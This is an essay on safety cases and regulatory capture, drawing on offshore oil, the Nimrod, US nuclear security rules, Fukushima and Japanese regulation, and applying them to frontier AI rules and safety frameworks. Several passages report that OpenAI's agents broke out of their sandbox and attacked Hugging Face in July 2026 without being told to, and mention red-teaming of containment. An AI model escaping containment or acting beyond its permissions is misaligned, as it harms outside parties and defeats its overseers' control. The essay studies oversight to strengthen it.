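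Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed the STPA method of hazard analysis, thinks the trouble begins with what a safety case requires people to do. Her *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) examines how regulators decide that a system is safe enough and what evidence they should demand. Her best-known objection concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises this objection alongside Haddon-Cave's.

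An engineer who has to show that a fuel system is safe will naturally collect the tests it passed. She may choose the harmless explanation for an ambiguous result, and once every claim in the argument has some evidence, she has little reason to keep looking. If her job were to find out how the system could start a fire, she would keep looking after the first reassuring test. The regulator may be misled too. In an email discussion, the safety researcher Andrew Rae described Leveson's view that a regulator who reads a safety case may adopt its writers' way of thinking, when it should be their opponent.

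Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and says researchers have shown that an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. By then railways and carmakers had to prepare safety cases, and medical device regulators were increasingly asking for them.

Others doubt that safety cases are especially prone to confirmation bias. Ladkin (2014) asked in the same email discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, why the people who approve aircraft designs under the American system don't suffer badly from it too. A contributor to another thread on that mailing list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew of companies that had presented the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and saw no systematic bias.

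These are experienced people's impressions, not measurements. The answer to Ladkin's question may be that aircraft assessors do suffer from it. Reviewers in several rounds accepted the Boeing 787's batteries largely on the strength of one test. Engineers under any regime usually hope their product will pass, and a checklist gives them no more reason to look for bad news than a safety case does. Leveson's warning is still sound, but it may apply to certification in general.

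The most common replies to criticism about confirmation bias accept that the bias exists and try to counteract it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises, but they consider this one credible.

One remedy is for the writers of a safety case to state, for each important claim, what would make it false and how they looked for that. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose advice Haddon-Cave endorsed, suggested that writers argue "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe", and point out where the risks are not yet under control. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename the documents "Risk Cases" for the same reason. A new name won't do much by itself, but writers need a way to report bad news without seeming to have failed. The Ministry of Defence guidance now has a section on what to do if a safety case concludes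 that the system isn't safe enough.

Independent review should also help, because a person who didn't write the argument has less reason to defend it. But the Nimrod case had an independent adviser and still failed. Kelly observed that teams often lack anyone with the skill to challenge a case, which is different from the skill to write one. A reviewer also needs access to the system, enough time, and a way to stop the project. A reviewer who sees only the finished document can check the argument for consistency but will have trouble noticing what the writers never looked for.

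Haddon-Cave also wanted safety cases to be succinct, home-grown (written in-house), accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". It's harder to hide an open hazard in 20 pages than in 2,000. A short case could leave out something important, but Cullen had already suggested that railway safety cases should explain the methods and include references to the details.

"Home-grown" means that the people who run the system help to write the case. Haddon-Cave also wanted military regulators or the armed services to draw up the cases instead of leaving this to industry. That would bring in people who knew the aircraft, but a regulator that helps to write a safety case may be reluctant to reject it. Cullen's offshore system avoids this problem because the company writes the case and HSE decides whether to accept it.

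Finally, somebody has to keep the safety case up to date. A safety case for the Nimrod should have changed when crews began refuelling it in the air, when leaks became common, and when the duct ruptured in 2004. Updating is difficult because the team that wrote the case has usually moved on to other work by then. A regulator can make updates more likely by requiring companies to get fresh approval after specified events, such as a serious incident or a major modification.

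### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

There is some evidence that offshore installations became safer as Britain introduced safety cases, but not much that shows the safety cases were responsible.

HSE looked at 13 installations whose safety cases included enough figures to compare the risk before and after planned improvements. The total expected deaths across the 13 fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the improvement, so the combined expected deaths on the other ten fell by only about 0.5 a year.

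These figures were estimates from the companies' own safety cases, not counts of deaths, and they assumed that the companies would finish the planned work. A company that wants its case accepted has a reason to estimate a low final risk, although HSE's assessors could challenge the calculation. HSE listed the quality of the risk models and their data as a problem that needed long-term work.

Even if the estimates were right, safety cases weren't the only possible cause. The deaths on Piper Alpha had frightened the industry. Companies modified their platforms before the new rules arrived, and a separate regulation from 1989 required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines. Researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies for HSE. Nine of the companies said the safety case regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other twelve mainly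 credited Cullen's report. The regulations came from that report, and some companies acted in anticipation of them, so the effects of the two are nearly impossible to separate.

Of the 1,102 workers who returned a questionnaire, 72% felt more confident because every installation would need an accepted safety case, but more than one in five wrongly thought that HSE wrote the cases. Workers' confidence is a poor measure of safety, and the Nimrod shows how misleading it can be.

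The regulations had cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, or roughly £6 million for each installation that submitted a case. HSE's economists expected benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion over 15 years, mostly from fewer ordinary accidents. In the early figures, companies could identify only small financial benefits.

HSE's evaluation didn't compare Britain with countries that rely on detailed rules, which would be the obvious test. Such a comparison would be difficult to do well because countries differ in their weather, the age of their platforms and how they count injuries. Many also mix safety cases with detailed rules, as Britain does. An international company may also use the same methods everywhere. In the Aberdeen survey, 15 of the 16 oil companies said that the British regulations had benefited their operations abroad, which makes the other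 countries where they operate a worse comparison group.

Disasters are also too rare for death statistics to be a reliable measure of safety. *Offshore Safety Management Systems* finds that a few major accidents have pushed up the North Sea's death statistics, although safety there is normally of a high standard. In *Safety on North Sea oil platforms*, the sociologist Charles Woolfson mentions about 400 deaths in 25 years. Piper Alpha accounted for 167 of them.

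Suppose an industry has a major disaster once every 25 years on average, and safety cases would halve that rate (both numbers are invented). Without safety cases, the chance of ten years with no disaster is e^(−10/25), or 67%. With them, it is e^(−10/50), or 82%. Someone who began with a 50% belief that safety cases halve the risk should raise it to only 55% after ten quiet years. A single disaster in that time wouldn't prove that safety cases had failed, either.

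Researchers can get more data by studying smaller failures such as gas leaks and broken valves. Woolfson reported that an inspection of Piper Bravo, which replaced Piper Alpha, found serious maintenance problems under the new regime. Woolfson also reported that, according to some sources, 11 important safety valves didn't work properly in a shutdown. This is worrying, but it concerns one platform, and small failures don't always predict large ones.

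The weak evidence for safety cases is a reason to be cautious about introducing them in another industry as though they had already been shown to work elsewhere. It doesn't justify preferring checklists, because, as Habli and colleagues point out, nobody has established whether most other safety activities are effective or worth their cost.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

AI researchers have been keen to borrow safety cases from other industries. Feakins and colleagues cite proposals for AI safety cases by Buhl and colleagues and Clymer and colleagues, among others. Britain's AI Security Institute has published sketches of possible safety cases, and Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework calls for safety cases reviewed by an internal governance body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that writers who look to nuclear power and similar industries for lessons on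 domestic AI safety rules are generally optimistic about adapting those lessons.

OpenAI took up safety cases after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 29 September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has seen before. The guidelines didn't cover how staff or customers use finished models.

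By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. Models now need a safety review before they move from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape its containment systems. This answers Leveson's criticism reasonably well, because it gives somebody the job of trying to prove the safety claim wrong.

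A safety case might have helped before the July attack. Its writers would have had to claim that agents in the test couldn't harm anyone outside, and the argument would have relied heavily on the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. A good reviewer would have asked what would happen if the agents got out. OpenAI now says the incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone.

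Such a safety case differs from the documents that AI law currently requires. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes how the company assesses and reduces the risks that Californian and European legislation covers. It applies to many models, while a safety case would have to justify a claim about one model.

Designs in the older industries are fairly stable, which is one of several advantages they had over AI developers. An oil platform may stand in the same place for decades, so engineers can spend two years on its safety case and still use the case for many years. AI developers release new models every few months, and training changes a model continuously, so a safety case may be out of date within days.

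The offshore regulator wanted to see a safety case for each new platform design while there was still time to change it. But detailed cases tended to arrive too late to influence the project, and early ones lacked much of the detail. An AI developer planning a training run faces a worse version of this problem, because nobody fully knows what the model will be able to do until it has been trained. One answer is to write a short case at the start, with limits on what the model may access, and require a new one whenever tests show an unexpected ability.

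AI developers also have little data on failures. If an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, its probability per trial is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A developer that has completed 300 training runs without an escape can therefore claim only that the chance of one is below about 1% per run. To show a chance below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 runs without an escape. Those runs would also have to resemble the next one, and a more capable model may be better at escaping than earlier models.

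Most importantly, nobody outside the company can refuse an AI safety case the way HSE can refuse one for an oil platform. None of the AI regimes in California, New York, Illinois, the European Union or China requires developers to get a safety case accepted by a regulator before they train or release a model. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements, which Congress has not yet passed.

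Developers can stop their own projects, and OpenAI has done so. In August 2026, it kept a significant number of training and evaluation jobs paused until they could meet stricter security requirements, and it later held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions probably cost a lot of money, which suggests that its internal reviews are more than a formality. But the reviewers are an advisory group inside the company and a committee of its foundation's board. If they accept a weak safety case, perhaps because a competitor is about to release something better, training can start without any government official's approval.

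For now, safety cases may be more practical for the promises in a response plan than for a whole AI model. "We can find and suspend a stolen model's account within two hours" is a narrow claim that doesn't change much when a new model comes out. A cloud provider could support it with staff rotas, contracts and drill results, and list the situations in which it would fail. The authority could also collect failure data quickly, because it can repeat the drill at will. After 60 unannounced drills without a failure, it could be 95% confident that the provider would fail less than about 5% of the time in emergencies like those tested.

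## Who shapes the scenarios, and in whose favour?

Whoever chooses the emergencies in a scenario library also decides what companies have to pay for. A cloud provider that must plan for the theft of an AI model has to pay for a night shift it could otherwise do without. Companies therefore care strongly about what is on the list, and they often know more about the dangers on it than officials do.

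After the industry objected, American nuclear regulators removed several weapons from the attack that power plants must be able to repel. Japanese regulators told power companies that they didn't need to plan for a total loss of electricity, then asked the companies to write the justification. The Japanese case is much stronger evidence of regulatory capture than the American one.

### How an industry gets its way

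The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually get the regulation they want, and that it mainly benefits them. One reason is that a few companies often bear most of a rule's cost, while each member of the public gains only a little from it.

Suppose adding a scenario to the library would cost each of five AI developers $40 million and save 100 million people an average of $5 each in expected harm. The public would gain $500 million and the companies would lose $200 million, so the scenario should be included. But each company would be willing to spend a few million dollars to keep it out, and few people would write to an official to save $5.

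Lobbyists can influence a regulator without bribes or threats because they often have information it lacks. An official who wants to know how fast a cloud provider can suspend an account will probably ask a cloud provider, which has an interest in the answer. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes government bodies in Britain, the United States and Japan that tested AI models but had no regulatory powers. The American institute had about a dozen staff at the time. An institute that can't demand access to a model has to stay on fairly good terms with the model's developer. Araujo and colleagues call this closeness productive, but report critics' concern that it might make the institutes less impartial.

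People also move between regulators and companies. In Japan, retiring officials have often taken jobs at companies they used to supervise, a practice called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". An official who hopes for such a job has a reason to be lenient with a future employer. Hiring from industry can help a regulator, since a former plant engineer knows which shortcuts to look for.

A shared outlook is harder to police, because nobody has to do anything wrong. Regulators and company engineers may have studied under the same professors and attended the same conferences. If they all think an emergency scenario is absurd, nobody will propose it for the library.

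### When does influence count as capture?

Industry influence alone doesn't prove capture. A company that points out a mistake in a scenario may save itself money and improve the library. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think people have often diagnosed capture on thin evidence. They reserve the word for regulation that an industry repeatedly and deliberately turns away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who alleges capture should be able to do three things:

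- describe what the public interest required, clearly enough for others to dispute it;
- show that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry tried to bring about the move, and did so effectively enough to explain a good part of it.

Suppose a panel removes a scenario about theft by employees from an AI scenario library after developers complain. The complaint and the removal aren't enough to establish capture. The panel may have removed the scenario because another one already covered the same response, in which case the developers were right.

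Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off without the regulation. Under weak capture, the industry has made the rules less useful, but they still do more good than harm, so abolishing the regulator would be a mistake.

### The attack that a nuclear plant must repel

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls its official scenario for an attack on a power plant the "design basis threat". It specifies the number of attackers, their weapons and equipment, the size of the vehicle bomb they might use, and the help they might get from an employee. The details are secret. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) is the public version of its report on how the Commission rewrote this scenario after the attacks of September 2001.

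The Commission's threat analysts began with what terrorists had done. They asked, for example, what kind of group had used a particular weapon, how often, how stable the country was, and how well defended the target was. In January 2003 they sent a draft to the nuclear industry, other federal agencies and state governments. The analysts kept studying intelligence while they received comments, and in April they sent a final draft to the commissioners, who voted on it.

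The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, objected to several parts of the draft. It won some of these arguments and lost others:

| Part of the attack | Industry's objection | Analysts' final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | None reported | An increase, based on the size of known terrorist cells | Accepted |
| Vehicle bomb | Too unlikely, and some sites lacked land for barriers | A smaller bomb, of the size the industry proposed | Accepted |
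| Weapons | Some cost too much to defend against, or belonged to an enemy state | Removed several, kept others | Removed two more |
| Violent employee | No cost-effective defence | Kept | Kept, but let plants reduce the risk by screening staff |
| Weight each attacker carries | None reported | A limit based on how fast attackers need to move | Reduced the weight |

The industry estimated that defending against one of the weapons would cost $1 million to $7 million per site at first, and up to $2 million a year afterwards. For all 65 sites, that comes to between $65 million and $455 million, plus up to $130 million a year. The industry said plants had already spent more than $1.2 billion on new security since September 2001.

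The analysts had good evidence for including the two weapons that the commissioners removed. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States. The other appeared in captured terrorist training videos and was easy to get. The document summarising the commissioners' changes gave no reason for removing either weapon.

Individual commissioners gave different reasons with their votes. One considered these the weapons of an "enemy of the United States", which a 1967 rule says plants needn't defend against. According to officials, the Commission wrote that rule with a Cuban attack on Florida in mind. Another commissioner agreed that terrorists had become more likely to use the weapons, but wanted staff to study whether private guards could reasonably be expected to cope.

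Commission officials told GAO that the analysts had changed their draft because of further analysis, not because the industry objected. GAO didn't claim to have disproved this, but it concluded that the process had created the "appearance" of industry influence, because the same people judged the threat and heard what defending against it would cost. GAO recommended that a separate office collect comments, and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for what a private guard force can reasonably handle.

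In its reply, NRC (2006) denied that its decisions were arbitrary. It argued that detailed criteria could restrict the commissioners' judgement too much, and that the commissioners had already explained their decisions in their voting records. It said it had taken comments during the analysis because plants needed better security quickly after the 2001 attacks, and that it had since gone back to finishing a proposal before asking for comments.

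The need for speed is a reasonable excuse for consulting early, but a weaker one for leaving the reasons scattered across several commissioners' votes, because a paragraph about two weapons wouldn't have taken long to write.

The case for capture is incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's standard, and at most this looks like weak capture. The industry asked for a smaller bomb and fewer weapons in the scenario, and got both. But it's hard to say what the public interest required. Power companies aren't expected to shoot down airliners, and the police or the army might be better placed to deal with some heavily armed attackers too. The industry also failed to get the violent employee removed from the scenario, and the new scenario was tougher than the one it replaced.

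Brian, of the watchdog group POGO, told Congress in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security* that GAO's report detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence". GAO had reported only the opportunity for influence and the appearance of it.

Removing a weapon from the scenario also makes the drills easier. Mock attackers may use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the scenario, although by 2006 the Commission had approved harder attacks for plants that volunteered after clearly defeating the first two. The guards' good results in later years are therefore evidence that they could stop the attack the Commission chose, which may be milder than the one its analysts first described.

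GAO later recorded that the Commission had carried out its recommendations. Threat analysts now give senior managers an initial assessment before they hear from the industry, and another branch is the first to evaluate the industry's comments. There is less evidence that the Commission carried out the recommendation on criteria. A 2007 rule clarified that an "enemy of the United States" usually means a foreign military force, but the recorded changes don't include the list of factors GAO had asked for or an explanation of how the commissioners would weigh them.

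### Fukushima's tsunami and blackout

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 flooded Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant to about 14 metres above sea level. The plant's main reactor buildings stood on ground at about 10 metres. The water destroyed emergency generators and electrical equipment, and without power the operators couldn't keep three reactor cores cool. The government ordered more than 146,000 people to leave their homes.

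*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. Japan's parliament appointed the commission, which interviewed 1,167 people.

When TEPCO began building the plant in 1967, it relied on the seismology of the time. Researchers later warned repeatedly that a bigger tsunami was possible. The industry estimated tsunami heights using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. NAIIC found that the society's process for choosing the method was unclear and that power companies were improperly involved. The main safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), then accepted the method as a standard without checking whether it was valid.

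From 2006, NISA and TEPCO knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA gave TEPCO no specific instructions. It also published nothing about its evaluation of the plant's tsunami defences and kept no records of it, so outside scientists had little chance to object.

TEPCO used probability selectively to justify doing nothing or delaying countermeasures. It relied on a biased calculation to argue that a large tsunami was unlikely, but it also argued that probabilistic methods were too uncertain to use in safety assessments.

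The evidence of collusion is strongest for the blackout. NISA told power companies that they didn't need to consider a total loss of power at a plant, because it was unlikely and other measures were in place. It then asked them to write a report justifying this. NISA failed to respond to several requests for information about this, so the commission had to use its legal powers to get it.

Japan also let power companies design their own measures for severe accidents, after a government panel's decision in 1991. Their plans covered internal causes such as operator error but left out earthquakes and tsunamis, even though both are common in Japan. Around 2010 the regulators began to favour binding rules, and the power companies' federation lobbied hard to delay the change. According to NAIIC, the companies wanted to avoid lawsuits and costly changes to existing reactors.

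The American regulator ordered extra safety measures at nuclear plants after the September 2001 attacks. NISA knew about these measures but didn't pass them on to TEPCO. NAIIC thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed them on and TEPCO had adopted them.

This was easier because regulators and companies had both told the public that nuclear power was safe, so planning for a disaster would have looked like an admission that it wasn't. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission began reviewing its disaster guidelines in 2006 to bring them up to international standards, but hadn't finished by 2011. It feared that stronger protection would alarm people living near plants and stir up opposition to a plutonium fuel project. International House of Japan (2026) describes this "safety myth" as a social taboo resting on the interests of the nuclear industry, and officials gave people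 "small peace of mind" at the expense of their safety.

In *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident “Made in Japan”?*, Nobuo Ikeda (2012), the president of a Japanese policy institute, agrees that the industry captured the regulator on tsunamis and power loss, but disputes much else in the report. He objects to the chairman's English preface, which blames Japanese habits such as obedience and groupism. The phrase "Made in Japan" doesn't appear in the Japanese version. He points out that American power companies lobby even harder, and that blaming Japanese culture would imply that plants elsewhere are safe.

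Ikeda also rejects the finding that the industry steered research on radiation towards more relaxed protection. He argues that the commission assumed the existing limits were too loose without checking the science. He believes that most radiation biologists consider the international recommendations too strict, a claim that many others would dispute. But he has found a weak point in the commission's argument, because anyone who says an industry moved a standard away from the public interest needs to show where the standard should have been.

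Incompetence could also be part of the explanation. Brookings' *Preventing Nuclear Meltdown* distinguishes capture from two other causes of regulatory failure: a lack of resources, and poor management and technical expertise. NAIIC found that NISA lacked expertise, and thought this had led to capture. An agency whose staff can't assess a tsunami model may accept a bad one even from an honest industry. But it takes little expertise to see the problem with asking a company to write the excuse for its own exemption.

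The blackout case therefore comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. Japan's rules didn't get weaker, but they stayed weak while other countries' rules improved, and the companies worked to keep Japan's weak. The public interest is also easier to identify here than in the American case, since a nuclear plant on a coast with frequent earthquakes plainly needs a plan for losing power.

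NAIIC recommended that the new regulator publish minutes of all its meetings with power companies and politicians. It also wanted the Diet to make the final choice of commissioners after taking outside advice, and a strict "no-return rule" to bar officials from going back to the bodies they came from. In September 2012 the government replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which it placed under the environment ministry instead of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

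This seems to have made some difference. A research summary from Japan-Zentrum, a centre for Japanese studies in Munich, argues that the new authority resisted capture and imposed safety rules that raised the power companies' costs. Other scholars see little change in Japanese nuclear policy overall. Both views could be right, because a safety regulator doesn't decide how much nuclear power a country wants.

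### Lobbying over AI rules

California's AI safety bill SB 53 changed while companies were lobbying over it. The Legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after many technology companies opposed it. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. Legislators removed this requirement in September, the same month the AI developer Anthropic endorsed the bill.

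Dropping the audits suited developers, and Illinois legislators have since decided that audits are worth having. These facts give some support to an argument for capture, but comparing versions of the bill can't establish who persuaded legislators to change it. Those legislators may have dropped the audits to avoid another veto. Even then, companies may still have influenced the outcome through the governor, and proving that would take records of who met whom and what they asked for.

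The European Union's Code of Practice is a closer parallel to choosing scenarios, because its drafters had to decide which risks every company must assess. The first draft, from November 2024, listed six, and the final Code lists four. The drafters removed large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research from the main list, although companies must still look for other systemic risks.

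Nearly a thousand people signed up to join the drafting, under independent chairs. AI developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, and campaigners complained that this gave the developers privileged access. A shorter list means less work for developers, but the drafters also had a legal reason to shorten it. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, while even a very simple program can discriminate. That reason applies less well to automated AI research, which depends on those capabilities.

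A company's support for a rule can be as hard to interpret as its opposition. AI companies backed two 2026 California bills on auditors and verifiers, AB 1405 and SB 813. A developer with good safety practices may want a credible outsider to confirm them. It may also prefer a private verifier to a government inspector, or expect the cost of verification to hurt its smaller competitors more.

Because of the last motive, large companies may sometimes want a longer list of scenarios. If preparing all the required plans costs $5 million a year, a company that earns $5 billion spends 0.1% of its revenue on them, and one that earns $50 million spends 10%. Mehta (2026) calls this a "compliance moat" in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* and suggests scaling the requirements to a developer's capabilities. SB 53 does something similar by reserving its heaviest duties for large developers.

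Experts on AI policy also change jobs often. The Carnegie Endowment's 2026 report on implementing SB 53, by Singer, Ziosi and others, lists 13 writers and 5 advisers, with notes beside six names giving a new employer. One writer has moved to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI. Another writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports.

None of this is evidence that the report is biased. Companies, states and charities all want to hire the people who understand frontier AI law well enough to write about it. But a state that wants independent experts for a scenario panel may find that many of the best candidates have recently worked for a developer or soon will.

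### When officials distort the list

Authorities have their own interests, so Mengesha's list of failures includes a bureaucratic version of capture. An agency that warns of ten dangers can ask for more staff than one that warns of three, and if no disaster happens, it can claim its work prevented one.

It's hard to tell exaggeration from caution. The US Department of Energy guards its own nuclear sites against sabotage, and after 2001 it generally set a tougher scenario than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did. The department included weapons that the Commission left out, even though the two agencies used similar intelligence about the size of terrorist groups. GAO described the Commission's scenario as less rigorous.

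The Commission's scenario may have been too mild, or the department's may have been too severe. The department pays its guards with public money and can ask Congress for more when the threat grows, while a power company has to pay for its guards itself. Each scenario leaned the way that suited whoever was paying. GAO doesn't accuse the department of exaggerating, and no attack on either kind of site has shown which scenario is more realistic.

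Governments can also shorten a list of scenarios for political reasons. In 2025 the US government changed the mission of its AI safety institute to emphasise standards and innovation. Mehta notes that the institute now concentrates its evaluations on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. Officials may sincerely prefer to focus on risks they can measure. But a scenario library limited to those three risks would leave out models that escape human control, which was part of what went wrong when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

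Mehta proposes a government clearinghouse that would collect developers' reports about dangerous capabilities and security breaches in the models they use internally. He also describes how a government could misuse it, a risk he calls "coordinator abuse". Officials could spy on companies' capabilities in the name of safety, force companies to cooperate with intelligence agencies or to build secret access into their models, or punish a company that had fallen out of political favour.

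A scenario library could be misused in much the same way. Officials who want to read people's conversations with chatbots could add a scenario about terrorists who use chatbots to plan attacks, then reject any response plan that doesn't store every conversation for five years. Because the scenario is plausible, the surveillance would look like preparation, and a company that objected would appear to be lobbying for a weaker library.

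Mehta suggests legal limits on how officials may use the reports, with penalties for violations. He would also have companies submit as little sensitive data as possible, let courts review the most serious decisions, and create an oversight board with seats for AI companies and civil society. The seats for companies might reduce the risk of abuse, but they also give the industry another way to influence the authority. He also recommends letting developers help set safety thresholds, to make the thresholds more legitimate. This could bring in useful knowledge, but it is hard to reconcile with his warnings about capture.

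### Rules for choosing scenarios

The simplest safeguard is to keep threat analysis separate from industry comment, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to do. If an AI panel kept its first list of scenarios, a legislator or auditor could compare it with the final list and see what changed after companies commented.

This separation protects the analysts from pressure, but companies can still persuade the people above them. The commissioners removed the last two weapons after the analysts had insisted on keeping them. Nobody outside the Commission can easily tell whether the newer procedure has led to better scenarios, because the details remain secret.

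So the authority should also publish its reason for each change. An entry might read: "We removed theft by a night-shift employee. Two developers asked for this and estimated it would save $30 million a year. Our analysts disagreed. The panel voted 5 to 4 to remove it because another scenario tests the same response." Readers could then check whether the other scenario does test that response. In Japan, NISA had asked the industry to supply a reason for ignoring blackouts, and publishing that reason would have been embarrassing for NISA.

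Publishing reasons has drawbacks. Attackers could learn from some explanations, so the authority might have to give those only to a legislative committee. Officials may also stop revising the library if every small correction needs a long justification. Something like this may have happened with the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A paragraph for each change would be enough, and spelling corrections would not need one.

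Rotating the panel's members, as Mengesha proposes, limits how long any company can benefit from a friendly member and brings in people who may notice what their predecessors missed. It works less well when there are few experts. If 60 people are qualified and 40 of them have taken money from an AI developer in the past three years, only 20 independent experts remain. They could fill a panel of nine twice, so with two-year terms the authority would run short of fresh independent members after four years.

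The authority could fill some seats with people who know about emergencies rather than AI, such as hospital managers, power-grid operators and former accident investigators. They couldn't judge every technical claim, but they would know to ask practical questions like who answers the phone at night. They would also be less likely to share the AI industry's assumptions about which scenarios are absurd.

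Panels can use industry experts more safely if members recuse themselves from matters that affect their own employer. Mehta would include company engineers in the groups that respond to incidents, but keep them out of their own company's cases. Recusal suits a dispute about one company, but it's much less useful for choosing scenarios, because every developer saves money when the panel drops an expensive one. An Anthropic engineer who steps aside for cases about Anthropic can still vote for a change that saves all the developers the same amount. Company engineers could instead give the panel evidence about scenarios without having a vote.

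Cooling-off periods make officials wait before joining a company they regulated, and are meant to reduce the influence of a promised future job. They also make public service less attractive to people who could earn far more elsewhere. Because there are so few experts, a long ban might deter so many recruits that the harm to the authority outweighed the gain in independence. Paying officials during the waiting period would help, and would probably cost little compared with the damage a bad scenario could cause.

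If developers choose and pay the evaluators who estimate how dangerous their models are, the panel may get estimates that understate the danger. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, from which the authority would hire evaluators. The experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat, which included central payment, supports this. But engineers there could check an auditor's pollution reading by repeating it, and there is no such check on a judgement that a scenario is too unlikely to include. Pooled funding would therefore probably improve the testing of models more than the choice of scenarios.

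The fund also needs protection from annual budget fights, so a levy fixed for several years would be safer. If the legislature can halve the fund every year, companies have a single target for their lobbying, and evaluators who know this may be cautious about upsetting those companies.

Sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it, are one of Mehta's answers to abuse by the state. A government that inherited the system would have to win a new vote to keep using it. But each renewal date would also let companies end a useful law by persuading legislators to do nothing. If a law needs renewal every five years and has a 20% chance of failing each time for reasons unrelated to its merits, its chance of surviving four votes is 0.8^4, or 41%.

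It may be better to put expiry dates on the most intrusive powers, such as the power to demand confidential records, and leave the duty to prepare for emergencies in place. Individual scenarios should have review dates rather than expiry dates. Every two years, the panel would have to explain its decision to keep, change or remove each scenario, but a scenario would stay in the library if the panel missed a review.

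## What do the AI plans filed and published so far show?

In their published plans, AI developers mostly name the same few dangers and commit to little about what they would do in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, vague wording was a smaller problem than detection. By its own account, OpenAI didn't know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

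### Grading the documents

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve that had been published. Six other companies had promised a framework but not published one.

The researchers, from the risk-management group SaferAI, turned practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance into 65 criteria. These cover four equally weighted areas: how a company finds risks, how it decides what level of risk is acceptable, what safeguards it will use, and who makes and checks the decisions. A company scores between 0% and 100% on each criterion. A bare mention gets 10%, and a structured approach with important gaps gets 50%. A company that says it "will" do something scores higher than one that says it "may consider"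 it, because outsiders can't hold a company to "may consider".

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI was close behind with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%.

| Area | Median | Best company | Score for copying the best answer to every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
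| Decisions and oversight | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

A score of 18% rates a company against a demanding standard and doesn't mean that the company is 18% safe. Stelling and colleagues chose that standard deliberately, and they acknowledge that the older industries took decades to reach it.

The last column is a better guide to what companies could do now, since at least one company has already written each of those answers. It's probably a little optimistic, because scoring involves judgement and taking the highest of twelve scores 65 times favours the cases where the scorers were most generous. But a typical company that closed only half the gap would reach 36%, more than any of the twelve scored.

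Stelling and colleagues call risk analysis the weakest area, although its median score is a point higher than the median for finding risks. The specific gaps matter more for emergency planning. No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of danger not already on its list. None reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words like "severe" without measurable criteria. For loss of control, companies typically described research they wanted to do rather than safeguards they had. It was also often unclear who had the final say on a pause.

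Of the twelve companies, only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or chains of events leading to harm. In one of Meta's scenarios, an AI system carries out an entire break-in to a well-defended corporate network without human help, for a purpose such as ransom. This is fairly close to what happened at Hugging Face, except that nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack the company. None of the twelve published estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios were.

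SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether the scores were generous.

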